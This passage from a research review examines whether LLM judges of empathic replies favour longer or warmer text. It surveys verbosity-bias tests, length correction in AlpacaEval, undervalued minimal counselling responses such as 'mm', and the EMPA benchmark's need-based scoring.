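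*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) later used an LLM judge with the Lend an Ear questions as its main measure. In an experiment with 968 people, personal feedback from an LLM coach raised participants' scores for supporting someone in distress. Independent raters who compared pairs of conversations also found the coached behaviour more empathic, which is evidence that the scores reflect something people recognise as empathy. But people who learn to acknowledge feelings and ask questions may also write more, so the raters and the LLM could still both have preferred longer replies.

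It is also uncertain how far agreement on replies written by people applies to replies written by chatbots. *What Users Cannot See* provides some reassurance, since two newer LLM judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters when scoring replies by GPT-5.6. Lay raters did worse, noticing by majority vote only 60% of the replies that both clinically trained raters thought had endorsed the user's view of events or of other people.

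Two studies of older models are less reassuring. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, LLM judges from three families rated a GPT-4 chatbot's messages to patients above clinicians' messages for empathy, completeness, correctness and clarity. Clinicians using the same rubric favoured the chatbot less consistently. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) found that an LLM may give its own replies higher empathy scores than people do, and that the gap was larger for replies on which people disagreed with one another. But in Kumar's study of human-written replies, the LLM was usually stricter than crowdworkers.

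## Whether automated judges reward length and warmth

Kumar and colleagues found that LLM judges can agree closely with experts, but the judges could still share the experts' biases. A more direct test is to change a reply's length or warmth and see how the judge's score changes. Such tests show that some judges favour padding on general tasks. In tests of empathy, longer and warmer replies also tend to get higher scores, but it is harder to tell whether the replies deserve them.

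### Padded answers on general tasks

Soumik tested five LLM judges on the 50 padded pairs described earlier, which covered maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. A model had expanded each short answer and was meant to add no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A judge that called every pair a tie would score 0.

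| Judge | Simple prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning and a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Llama and both Gemini models favoured longer answers whatever the prompt. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards shorter answers. But Claude's −0.12 means only that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. Both judges also leaned the other way when Soumik asked them to reason before choosing, and developers have since replaced most of these models. Anyone who relies on an LLM judge therefore has to measure its bias with the prompt and kind of task they plan to use.

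The scores are only a rough measure of a preference for padding, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer answer.

On Soumik's 25 truncated pairs, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o and Claude with the simple prompt could tell useful length from padding. Llama's results on the two tests could also be explained by a preference for long answers.

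Judges can also respond to layout. When Soumik kept the content the same, Claude and the two Gemini models strongly preferred headings and bullet points to plain prose, with bias scores of 0.68 to 0.76. A long reply set out as a list could win because of its layout, which would look like a preference for length. The preference for formatting was much weaker for creative writing, which is probably closer to a supportive message than a coding answer is.

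It is unclear how far any of this applies to empathy. Extra text that adds no facts is padding in an answer about coding, but "It makes sense that you're dreading tonight" may be the most useful sentence in a reply to the nursing student, even though it adds no facts.

The link between length and scores persists in newer work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question, scored by the same LLM judge. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, and in a second set of multi-turn conversations the gain was between 1.66 and 3 places. These are correlations, and longer medical answers may well be more complete.

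### How much each extra word adds to an empathy score

Jisun (2026) measured the same link for empathy in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*. Jisun mainly tested whether changing a model's internal activity changes how empathic its replies are. To do this, Jisun recorded the activity while models read exchanges that scored high or low on EPITOME's interpretation criterion. The average difference in activity between the high-scoring and low-scoring exchanges gives a "direction", a pattern of activity associated with expressed understanding.

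Jisun then removed this pattern, had Gemma 2, a small Google model, reply to 50 prompts, and compared the replies with ones written after removing random patterns. A GPT-4o judge scored every reply from 1 to 7 for cognitive and for affective empathy. Removing the pattern lowered the cognitive score by 0.40, but it also shortened the replies from an average of 100 words to 66. The lower score could reflect less understanding, fewer words or both.

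To separate the effect of length from that of removing the pattern, Jisun fitted a regression that predicted each score from both. Each extra word was associated with a cognitive empathy score 0.0067 points higher. The replies had lost about 34 words, which at that rate accounts for 0.23 points of the drop and leaves 0.17. Comparing only replies to the same prompt reduced the remainder to 0.13, which was no longer statistically significant.

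| Change after removing the pattern | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for length and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge, cognitive empathy (1–7) | −0.40 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o judge, affective empathy (1–7) | −0.24 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Trained classifier, cognitive empathy (0–2) | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

At 0.0067 points per word, 60 extra words would add about 0.4 points. The nursing student's 55-word reply would gain a quarter of a point over the 18-word one. These gains are small on a seven-point scale, but they could determine which of two similar chatbots scores higher.

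The last row of the table comes from a small classifier that Jisun trained on EPITOME's human labels. It didn't significantly reward length, and its drop was almost the same after full adjustment. This is partly because it reads only the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 50 words, so it can't reward most of what a longer reply adds.

Its result matters for interpreting GPT-4o's. If the opening of the replies did show less understanding, some of GPT-4o's original drop of 0.40 probably reflected a real effect, and the adjustment may have removed part of it. Jisun warns of this problem. Removing the pattern shortened the replies, so length may be one way it reduced empathy. Because nearly every reply got shorter, the estimate for equal lengths also relies partly on extrapolation.

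Jisun says the judge rewards length and links this to verbosity bias. But the regression did not measure the content of the extra words, so the 0.0067 points include any credit the judge gave for understanding expressed in them. The figure also comes from one judge and fairly short replies, and might not hold for replies of several hundred words.

A score that ignores length is not necessarily better. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and ending. In the middle, one reply named the person's particular experience and the other gave a general acknowledgement. The classifier scored the specific reply higher in only 11 of the 16 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. When six volunteers compared eight pairs that differed in understanding, they picked the more understanding reply 21 times out of 47. So the study has no reliable human ratings to show which instrument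 was right.

LLM judges also disagree more about cognitive empathy (understanding) than about affective empathy (warmth). Jisun had a second LLM judge score the replies of three models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its agreement with GPT-4o was 0.70 to 0.84 on affective empathy, but only −0.02 to 0.44 on cognitive empathy. A chatbot's score for cognitive empathy may therefore depend heavily on which judge a developer chooses.

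### Caring and colder replies of similar length

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tested automated judges on replies that differed less in length. For each question in their Empathy Preference Benchmark, GPT-4o wrote a caring reply and a colder one with similar length and practical content, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral reply. People rated each reply from 1 to 5 for empathy, and the researchers checked how often each judge ranked two replies in the same order as people did.

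| Evaluator | Caring reply and short neutral reply | Caring reply and colder reply of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| Five-level classifier trained by Shi and colleagues | 90.7% | 60.7% |
| SocioT Warmth | 11.7% | 50.7% |

The caring replies were longer as well as warmer, so a program that only counted words would probably have done about as well as GPT-4o. The 98.7% is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4o recognises empathy. It is not evidence of verbosity bias either, because people also rated the caring replies higher.

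It is hard to tell whether the 57.2% is close to guessing, because Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements. GPT-4o gives whole-number scores, so two similar replies can easily get the same one. If it ordered 57 out of 100 pairs as people did, reversed 18 and scored 25 equally, its result would be 57%, even though it agreed with people on 76% of the pairs where it gave different scores. The researchers do not report how many ties there were.

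The human ratings are also noisy. Each reply's label is the median of only three to five ratings, and nobody rated more than one reply to the same question. Shi and colleagues found that people differ widely in how strictly they rate, so one reply may have a higher median only because more generous people rated it. This noise can reverse the order of two similar replies, though it hardly matters when one reply is caring and the other is curt.

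The difference between a caring reply and a colder one can be subtle. In one published example, someone moving house has packed all the cutlery and has nothing to eat a takeaway with. The caring reply says "I understand how frustrating it is", and the colder one opens with "These things happen to everyone", which some people would find comforting. The colder reply is longer, at 68 words against 49, so a judge with a verbosity bias would tend to choose the wrong one.

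GPT-4o agreed with people more often when the contrast between replies was clearer. It matched them 71% of the time on questions with a checkable answer, such as how many flowers someone has planted, but 50% of the time on everyday problems such as the missing cutlery. On the checkable questions, a colder reply might just work through the arithmetic.

Shi and colleagues trained four evaluators on about 45,000 texts with empathy scores. On the similar-length pairs, the best result from these evaluators was only 3.5 percentage points above GPT-4o's. They give fractional scores, so they should rarely produce exact ties. Since they still did little better than GPT-4o, ties are probably not the main reason for its low figure. The noisy labels may limit every evaluator, or the differences within pairs may be too subtle for any of them to detect.

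The fall from 98.7% to 57.2% does not measure verbosity bias, because the similar-length pairs also differ less in content and in how obvious the empathy is. The researchers also toned down stock apologies and reassurances in these pairs, which would make them harder for a judge that relies on such phrases. They suggest that verbosity may mislead LLM judges when two replies are similar, but they did not test this.

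The clearest sign of a length effect in the benchmark is a bias toward short replies. SocioT Warmth is an older automated score that uses a small language model, GPT-2, to estimate how warm a text's wording is. It agreed with people on 11.7% of the pairs with a short neutral reply, so it usually scored that reply as warmer. When the lengths were similar, it agreed with people on about half of the pairs.

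Shi and colleagues also tried the score on eight short texts. "Just OK." got the highest mark, 0.187. The longest text, a 23-word reply with a remark on how tough things sounded, an apology and an offer to listen, got the lowest, 0.091. Eight examples are weak evidence on their own, but they fit the larger result. A developer who used this score to look for a warm chatbot could end up choosing a terse one.

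### When a prompt asks for more warmth

Shi and colleagues also tested how an LLM judge responds to warmth. They had two models answer mental health questions under four prompts. The minimal prompt banned emotional language, and the extreme one made emotional connection the highest priority. A GPT-4o judge scored the answers for empathy from 1 to 5.

| Warmth requested | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
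|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3.67 | 3.47 |
| Light | 3.91 | 3.75 |
| Moderate | 4.18 | 4.04 |
| Extreme | 4.73 | 4.69 |

The scores could have risen steadily without any bias in the judge, because the warmer prompts called for more than warm wording. The moderate prompt included an instruction to acknowledge people's feelings, and the extreme one included an instruction to express deep understanding of them. If the models followed these instructions, their answers deserved higher scores. The judge's rubric also reserves the top score for replies that are "highly compassionate, validating, nuanced, and emotionally precise", so the judge may have been applying the rubric correctly. The answers may also have become longer, but the researchers do not report their lengths.

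The size of the last step is more suspicious. For both models, going from moderate to extreme warmth raised the score about twice as much as either earlier step. By contrast, human ratings of GPT-4 hardly changed when Lee and colleagues asked it for very high empathy, and Kadambi's participants felt little better understood at the highest level of affective empathy than at the medium one. Those studies used other models and prompts, so this is only a hint that the judge keeps rewarding warmth after people stop. Testing it would require people to rate the same four sets of answers.

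Another of Shi's prompts told the model to respond to emotional messages with one or two sentences of validation and then focus on helping. GPT-4o-mini scored 3.35 with this prompt, even lower than with the one that banned emotional language. Llama scored slightly higher with it than with the minimal prompt. The researchers think GPT-4o-mini took an instruction to avoid unnecessary warmth too far. The judge might also have undervalued brief validation, but we can't tell without human ratings.

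Jisun faced a similar problem when adding, rather than removing, a pattern of activity linked to emotional reactions. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, this raised the classifier's affective score by 0.29 on its two-point scale and lowered its cognitive score by 0.12. Jisun notes that the classifier cannot show whether the replies became more empathic or only more emotional in tone.

Emotionally intense replies are not always long, so controlling for length does not control for intensity. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), LLM judges scored 1,200 replies for sycophancy. Longer replies generally got higher scores, with correlations above 0.5 in two of the seven categories. The researchers could not tell whether the judges were reacting to length or whether longer replies contained more flattery. But in the category about validating people's egos, the correlation was slightly negative, because the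 most sycophantic replies were short and gushing. An empathy judge that gave higher scores to gushing replies would still favor them after a correction for length.

### Correcting a judge's scores for length

AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Developers then found that they could raise their models' rankings by making them wordier. In response, Dubois and colleagues introduced what is now the standard correction in 2024, using the regression described earlier.

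In an invented example, a chatbot's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the regression gives the chatbot −0.4 for its own quality and +0.76 for its length. Without the instruction term, the predicted win rate is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Setting the length term to zero as well lowers it to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, which makes the chatbot seem worse than the baseline instead of better.

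The correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's rankings are based on users' votes between two anonymous models. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers moved up 20 places on AlpacaEval.

Even apart from the risk of removing real understanding, the method would be difficult to apply to empathy because the correction would be hard to check. Dubois and colleagues could check theirs against a large set of human votes. The equivalent for empathy would be ratings from the people who received the replies, but such ratings are scarce. Third-party votes might contain the same bias that the correction is meant to remove.

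The regression also estimates one length effect for each chatbot and applies it to every message. The instruction term accounts for differences in task difficulty, but not for differences in how long a reply people want. A student who wants help planning a conversation may need 150 words, while one who has just said "I can't talk about it" may need ten. The regression adjusts for extra words in the same way in both cases.

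Correcting for length can also give short replies too much credit. Dubois and colleagues realised that a developer could deliberately cut short the answers their model handled badly, so that the regression would attribute the low scores to length and raise them. To discourage this, they limited how large the length effect could become. The same error could occur in empathy ratings without any cheating. If a chatbot turns curt whenever it fails to understand someone, the correction may attribute the low scores to brevity instead of the failure.

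Later methods don't solve these problems. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues separate two influences on a judge's preference: the amount of information in an answer, which depends on length, and qualities such as correctness, which don't. Acknowledging the student's fear would probably count as information, so removing the influence of information could also remove credit for empathy. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* estimates the bias from the average score of replies of similar length and subtracts it. If longer replies in a dataset usually show more understanding, the method also subtracts credit for that understanding.

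A more modest use of length control is to check whether a result depends on length. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), the researchers asked two current models for concise, default and detailed answers. The detailed answers were three to four times as long as the concise ones and scored higher, perhaps because a longer answer has more chances to meet the rubric's criteria. The researchers used these results to adjust the scores of ten models, but they present the adjusted scores only as a sensitivity analysis and warn that length still affects scores.

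Other researchers try to prevent the bias by changing the judge's instructions. In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tells a judge of emotional-support conversations that a brief reply with good technique should outscore a wordy one full of therapeutic vocabulary. Chacón Sartori also had the judge score 57 conversations a second time, using five yes-or-no questions per metric instead of a general scale. The stricter rubric revealed inflated scores on 10 of the 19 metrics. This comparison does not test whether the instruction about brevity works.

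*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) uses explicit word limits because very long replies may burden someone in distress. When the judge compares two replies, it ignores length below 300 words. A winning reply of 300 to 480 words has its margin cut by one level, and a longer one must be much better to win at all. These limits would stop a chatbot from winning through length alone. But they don't take into account what the user wrote, so they would penalise a 310-word answer to a page about a bereavement but not a 290-word answer to a brief mention of a rough day.

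## Counselling replies of a few words

Counsellors often answer a client with only a word or two, such as "mm" or "I see", which shows attention and lets the client continue. These minimal responses can be good replies, but they are hard to rate for empathy because they contain almost nothing a rater could point to as evidence of understanding.

### Why counsellors say so little

The University of Cambridge's *Guidelines for listening* (2019) recommend saying "mm" or "yes", or repeating the speaker's last few words. In *When 'listeners can't talk'*, Danby, Butler and Emmison (2009) analysed phone and web sessions at an Australian helpline for children and young people. They found that counsellors use "Mm hm" to show they know the client hasn't finished, and to invite the client to go on.

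Qi (2026), in *When Less Is More*, gives an example from a transcript. A client says she has smoked for 40 years, since she was 14, the counsellor says "Mm-hmm", and the client goes on to mention the times she quit. If the counsellor had asked how she started, she would have had to answer that and might not have mentioned quitting. A long reply can interrupt the client even in a text chat, because she has to read it and deal with whatever it raises.

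Long replies may be especially hard to take in during a crisis. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) argue that people under acute stress can absorb little at once, so listening should come before advice. They had four models, since replaced, talk to simulated people who had just learned of a relative's dementia. The models talked 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the simulated people. By contrast, in the real text sessions that Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected for *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling*, counsellors wrote shorter messages than their clients, averaging 24 Chinese characters to the clients' 32.

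Talking less is not enough to earn a high score for crisis skills, though. In Fonseca's study, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same ratio of talking to listening, but an LLM judge scored GPT-4.1 at 22.9 out of 36 and Claude at 31.1.

Evidence that minimal responses help clients is also modest. *Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026) analysed 6,589 role-played counselling sessions in Japanese, each rated by the person playing the client. Brief signals of listening made up 7.5% of counsellors' utterances in the top-rated third of sessions and 5.7% in the bottom third, but they did not correlate with how much the client's distress fell during the session. Praise for the client's efforts and strengths was associated with higher ratings and falling distress. Counsellors also wrote more utterances per session in the top third (about 53, compared with 41), so the brief signals may simply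 be a sign that the conversation was flowing.

Minimal responses can fail, too. *How Speakers Orient to the Notable Absence of Talk* describes a therapy session in which the therapist left room for the patient to say more, the patient stayed silent, and the therapist had to restart the topic. The effect of minimal responses may also depend on what the speaker believes about the listener. In *Anticipating distracted addressees*, people told jokes more vividly to attentive listeners, who gave more feedback, but only if the tellers had expected attention. If the same is true of chatbots, a reply like "mm" may do little for a user who doubts that anything is listening.

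### Counting minimal responses

Qi counted minimal responses in seven sets of counselling conversations, three collected from people and four written by LLMs. The definition covers listening signals such as "uh-huh" and brief empathic remarks such as "that sounds difficult", as long as they contain no question or suggestion.

Qi first used simple rules to find candidates. The counsellor's turn could have at most 15 characters in Chinese or Japanese, or 10 words in English. The client's next turn had to have at least 10 characters or 5 words, as a sign that the client had carried on. Keyword lists filtered out questions, suggestions, thanks, greetings and the like. GPT-5.4-mini then classified each remaining candidate in context as a listening signal, a brief empathic remark or something else. Qi checked 100 examples of each category in each human dataset, and at least 94% were classified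 correctly.

| Dataset | Source | Counsellor turns | Minimal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnnoMI | English transcripts of face-to-face sessions | 4,859 | 20.7% |
| KokoroChat | Japanese role-played text sessions | 237,735 | 4.8% |
| PsyDial-D4 | Chinese online text sessions | 90,031 | 4.0% |
| Four LLM-written datasets | English and Chinese | 911,276 | 0.008% (74 responses) |

AnnoMI's figure may be high because its sessions were spoken, and people make such sounds all the time in speech. The fairest comparison is therefore between the Chinese text sessions, where minimal responses made up 4.0% of turns in the human set and about 0.02% in the three LLM-written sets.

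The human figures are probably too low, because Qi's rules excluded every minimal response after which the client wrote little. In 520 of the sessions collected by Li and colleagues, trained annotators labelled 11.9% of counsellors' utterances as "minimal encouragement", which averaged 2.5 characters. The full collection has the same number of sessions and counsellors as PsyDial-D4, so the two probably draw on the same conversations.

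### A drop in quality from 2.23 to 0.41

Qi then tested whether models would give minimal responses where human counsellors had. Qi selected moments in the three human datasets where the counsellor had given a minimal response, and used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to confirm that each moment was suitable. This left 284 in Chinese, 300 in Japanese and 299 in English.

At each moment, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the counsellor's next reply. The general prompt was only a request for the reply. A second prompt included an instruction to prefer a minimal response while the client was describing feelings or experiences. The same two models that had confirmed the moments then judged the replies. They scored quality with a rubric from *CPsyCoun* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and separately rated how likely each reply was to interrupt the client, from 0 (best) to 5.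 The table shows the Chinese results for GPT-5.4, a leading model when Qi ran the tests, and for the human counsellors.

| | GPT-5.4, general prompt | GPT-5.4, told to prefer minimal responses | Human counsellors | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 132 | 9 | 5 | – |
| Minimal responses | 0% | 97% | 100% | – |
| Comprehensiveness | 2.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Professionalism | 2.96 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 3 |
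| Authenticity | 2.97 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 3 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Quality (average of the four) | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 2.25 |
| Interruption | 3.62 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 |

GPT-5.4's long replies got nearly the highest possible quality score, while the replies that real counsellors had chosen got about a fifth of that. The pattern was the same in Japanese, where the second prompt lowered GPT-5.4's quality score from 2.12 to 0.63 and improved its interruption score (lower is better) from 2.81 to 0.26. In English, Qi tested only the older Llama 3, whose quality score fell from 1.98 to 0.73.

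Qi concludes that LLM-based evaluation may undervalue minimal responses. That is a fair reading of the scores, but the scores don't show that LLM judges have a verbosity bias or underrate the empathy of short replies.

### A biased judge or a badly chosen rubric

A judge is biased if it gives a reply a score that the rubric does not justify. But even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can rank replies in the wrong order for the purpose at hand, in which case the rubric is badly chosen. A better judge would fix the bias, but it would follow a bad rubric more closely, so the rubric itself would have to change.

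Much of the penalty in Qi's study comes from the rubric. Comprehensiveness depends on whether a reply reflects the client's basic information and psychological problems, which "mm" cannot do. Professionalism includes diagnosing the problem and following the stages of a consultation in order. These are reasonable demands on a whole conversation, but Zhang and colleagues apply them to each reply and average the results, so a counsellor loses points for each reply that only shows they are listening. Comprehensiveness and professionalism account for about two thirds of GPT-5.4's drop in quality. Full marks for authenticity would have raised the human counsellors' average only to 1.06.

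The rubric also hardly measures empathy. One item is whether the reply reflects understanding and empathy for the client, but it is worth only about half a point out of nine. A low quality score is therefore weak evidence of a low empathy rating.

The rubric explains the authenticity scores less well. It gives one of the three points for avoiding long statements and being consistent with real counselling. The human replies were as short as possible and came from counselling sessions, so they should have earned that point, but they averaged only 0.59 out of 3 for authenticity. GPT-5.4's 132-character replies, over five times the average length of a counsellor's message in Li's data, scored 2.97. The judges also gave the human replies almost nothing for professionalism, although one item in that category credits counselling techniques and textbooks teach minimal responses as a technique.

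The judges probably marked short replies down more than the rubric required. The prompt may have contributed, because it instructs the judge to ignore length but also to award a point for avoiding long statements. The judges also scored all the models' replies to the same moment together, and "mm" may look worse next to a full paragraph than it would alone.

Length alone did not determine the raters' scores, though. MindChat, a Chinese counselling model, wrote longer replies on average than another model, PsyDial-Pi4 (58 characters against 47), but got a lower quality score (1.04 against 1.22). The raters could also see the point of a short reply, since they rated the same short replies as almost certain not to interrupt.

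Unlike the quality score, the interruption score is biased in favour of short replies, because "mm" can hardly interrupt anyone. The judges also saw the client's next message, which responded to the human counsellor's "mm", so the client would seem to have ignored any reply that asked a question. Qi reports a correlation of 0.89 between higher quality and more interruption, but this adds little because the measures almost guarantee that short replies do badly on quality and well on interruption.

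A rubric for empathy could have the same problem. On EPITOME, "I see" would probably score zero on all three criteria, since it expresses no feeling, interprets nothing and asks nothing. Lend an Ear might do better because one of its questions covers encouraging the client to elaborate. Jisun found that a judge's empathy scores rose slightly with each extra word, which is a better reason to suspect bias than Qi's quality scores.

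### What a fair test would need

Qi chose only moments that suited a short reply. A model that answered "mm" to everything would have scored 100% for minimal responses, so GPT-5.4's 97% does not show that it would use them only when they fit. Its 0% with the general prompt is better evidence of a weakness, but a second human counsellor might reasonably have written a full sentence at some of the same moments. Qi also warns that a chatbot that keeps saying "Hmm" could become irritating.

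A fair test would include moments when counsellors wrote longer replies. If the nursing student writes "I failed my exam again" and is still typing, "mm" leaves her free to mention her mother, but it doesn't help if she has just asked how to tell her mother. For each moment, researchers could write a minimal response, a longer reply that adds understanding, and a padded reply that adds only words. Judges would score each reply separately, without seeing what the client wrote next.

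The researchers would then ask experienced counsellors and LLM judges to apply the same rubric. If the counsellors also gave "mm" a low score when they considered it the best reply, the rubric would be at fault. If they gave it a high score and the LLM judges didn't, the LLM judges would be biased. Running the test with both the CPsyCoun rubric and an empathy rubric would show whether the problem extends to empathy ratings.

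Clients' ratings would be needed as well, preferably for whole sessions, because the value of a minimal response lies partly in what the client says afterwards. Such a test should also be able to find that minimal responses deserve less credit than Qi assumes. (EMPA, the subject of the next section, discounts passive listening.)

### How training could make replies longer

The way developers produce synthetic conversations leaves little room for minimal responses. To make the dataset CPsyCounD, Zhang and colleagues started from counsellors' case reports, which summarise sessions in the third person and contain no dialogue, so any "mm" in the original session was already lost. An LLM then wrote both sides of a conversation that had to cover four stages, from introductions to a closing review, in 5 to 15 rounds. The conversations average 8.7 rounds, so the counsellor has to cover a whole case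 in about nine replies, and each one has to move it forward. A counsellor in Li's sessions, by contrast, wrote about 39 messages.

The prompt asked for turns of under 50 characters, but Qi found only one minimal response among the dataset's 24,220 counsellor turns, and 44% of the turns ended with a question mark. Asking for brevity seems to produce short replies that still do much more than acknowledge the client. Part of the problem may be that the dialogue is written from imagination. *What dialog is absent from constructed dialog?* found that storytellers also leave out utterances like "mm" when they quote conversations.

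Training on synthetic conversations seems to make models less likely to give minimal responses. In Qi's Chinese test, two models trained this way, SoulChat2.0 and MindChat, gave minimal responses 0% and 0.35% of the time. PsyDial-Pi4, trained on human sessions, gave them 12.7% of the time. The three models don't all share the same base model, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

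The Japanese results include a cleaner comparison of one model before and after training. Qi trained a Japanese-adapted version of Llama 3.1 on KokoroChat's human conversations, leaving out those used in the test. The model's share of minimal responses rose from 2.7% to 82.7%, and its interruption score improved from 2.63 to 0.32, but its quality score fell from 1.40 to 0.69.

A developer who relied on that quality score would discard the model that had learned to reply more like a counsellor. A developer who used the same score to select synthetic conversations for training would remove the few minimal responses they contain, leaving the next model even fewer to learn from. Qi did not test this cycle, but it requires only that developers trust the rubric, even if the judge is unbiased.

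## EMPA, a score for whether support meets the user's need

*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, also called EMPA, for measuring whether a chatbot gives the kind of empathy a particular user needs. The chatbot supports a simulated user over many turns while an LLM judge keeps a running total of what the user still needs. Juan's demand-and-supply formula compares amounts of empathy, whereas EMPA separates the needs for understanding, emotional support and help finding the will to act. A reply scores more for meeting a larger need.

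Researchers at the company Nature Select designed EMPA partly to stop chatbots from earning credit for long or emotional replies that do not help.

### The persona, the simulated user and the judge

Each test starts from a scenario based on real conversations collected by a professional crowd team. An LLM picked out the passages that called for empathy and recorded their main psychological features. In a manual check of 200 samples, it was right 91% of the time. An LLM then turned these features into a fictional person with a personality, a life history and a current crisis.

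One such person is Lin Xiaoyue, a 23-year-old who has quit her job to prepare for a graduate entrance exam. She studies from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m., and her mock exam scores have stopped improving. Her persona card gives motivation the highest priority, emotional support a medium one and cognitive empathy a low one. She wants someone to recognise why she took the risk. She already has a study plan, and slogans such as "Hard work always pays off" irritate her. A long reply full of study tips would therefore help her little, even if the tips were good.

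An LLM plays the person and talks to the chatbot under test. At regular intervals, a judge scores the chatbot's latest replies against the persona card. A "director" reads the judge's report and can have the simulated user bring up a memory, change the pace or approach of the conversation, or end it. The chatbot sees only the conversation, so it has to infer what the person needs.

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the user, the judge and the director. A conversation can last up to 45 turns, and the chatbot fails if the user's state gets worse for five turns in a row. Because one model fills all three roles, the user's reactions are not an independent check on the judge. The judge's mistakes could also compound, because if it underrates a reply, the director may make the user less receptive.

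### How the judge rates the initial need

Before the conversation starts, the judge rates the person from 0 to 3 on nine indicators, three for each kind of empathy. A scoring key converts the ratings into negative points. Each level is worth −2 points on four of the indicators and −3 on the three that record how much the person cares about each kind of empathy. It is worth −4 on the last two, which record how well the person hides their feelings and how far the crisis touches their core values. Zhang and colleagues gave these two the most weight because they may determine whether a reply can reach the person at all, but did not test other weights.

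An invented rating of the nursing student from the earlier example shows how the key works. She is very upset but hides it, mainly wants emotional support, and still has some ability to act.

| Kind of need | Indicator | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Complexity of the situation | 1 (basic common sense is enough) | −2 |
| | Depth of understanding needed | 1 (shallow) | −2 |
| | Priority | 1 (secondary) | −3 |
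| Affective | Intensity of emotion | 2 (strong) | −4 |
| | How hidden the emotion is | 2 (masked) | −8 |
| | Priority | 3 (highest) | −9 |
| Proactive | Loss of ability to act | 1 (moderate ability left) | −2 |
| | Relevance to core values | 0 (irrelevant) | 0 |
| | Priority | 0 (irrelevant) | 0 |

Adding the points for each kind gives the need vector *P* = (−7, −21, −2). A person who needs nothing would be at (0, 0, 0). The student's distance from that point, written ‖*P*‖, is the square root of 7² + 21² + 2², or about 22.2. The 30 people in the benchmark average 32.3, so she would be one of the easier cases.

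The judge rates the emotion a person hides as well as the emotion they express, so it can detect distress that Juan's formula would miss. But it can do this only because the persona card describes the person's feelings, and no such card exists for a real user.

### Separate marks for progress and regression

The judge marks each reply for progress and, separately, for regression (doing harm) on all three kinds of empathy.

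| | +1 | +3 | −2 | −4 or −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Captures what the person means | Gives them a new view that changes how they understand the problem | Misses the main point, or hides thin understanding behind rhetoric | Seriously misreads them or denies their experience (−4) |
| Affective | Validates a feeling they expressed | Recognises a deeper feeling they did not express | Has the wrong tone, or offers stock sympathy | Blames them for their feelings, or keeps repeating stock phrases (−5) |
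| Proactive | Affirms something they have done | Changes their motivation or removes a psychological barrier | Lectures them, or encourages them with a formula | Denies their values or implies that their efforts are pointless (−5) |

The judge must support each mark with a quotation from the reply and an explanation. The two marks are then added, so a reply that identifies a hidden feeling but uses stock phrases of sympathy gets 3 − 2 = 1 for affective empathy. Concrete advice alone earns at most 1 point for proactive empathy, no matter how much the reply gives.

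On all three kinds of empathy, the rubric also penalizes performative language, such as piled-up metaphors or grand phrases unrelated to the person's situation. None of Kumar's 21 questions penalized excessive emotion.

### Effective work

A reply's three totals form its own vector, *v*. EMPA compares this with the ideal direction, which points from the user's current state towards (0, 0, 0):

$$v^* = \frac{-P}{\|P\|} \qquad\qquad \Delta E = v \cdot v^* = \|v\|\cos\theta$$

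Dividing by ‖*P*‖ gives the direction a length of 1. For the student, the direction is (0.315, 0.945, 0.090), so a point of affective empathy counts three times as much as a point of cognitive empathy and about ten times as much as one of proactive empathy. The reply's "effective work", Δ*E*, equals the strength of the reply, ‖*v*‖, multiplied by the cosine of the angle θ between what the reply provides and what the user needs.

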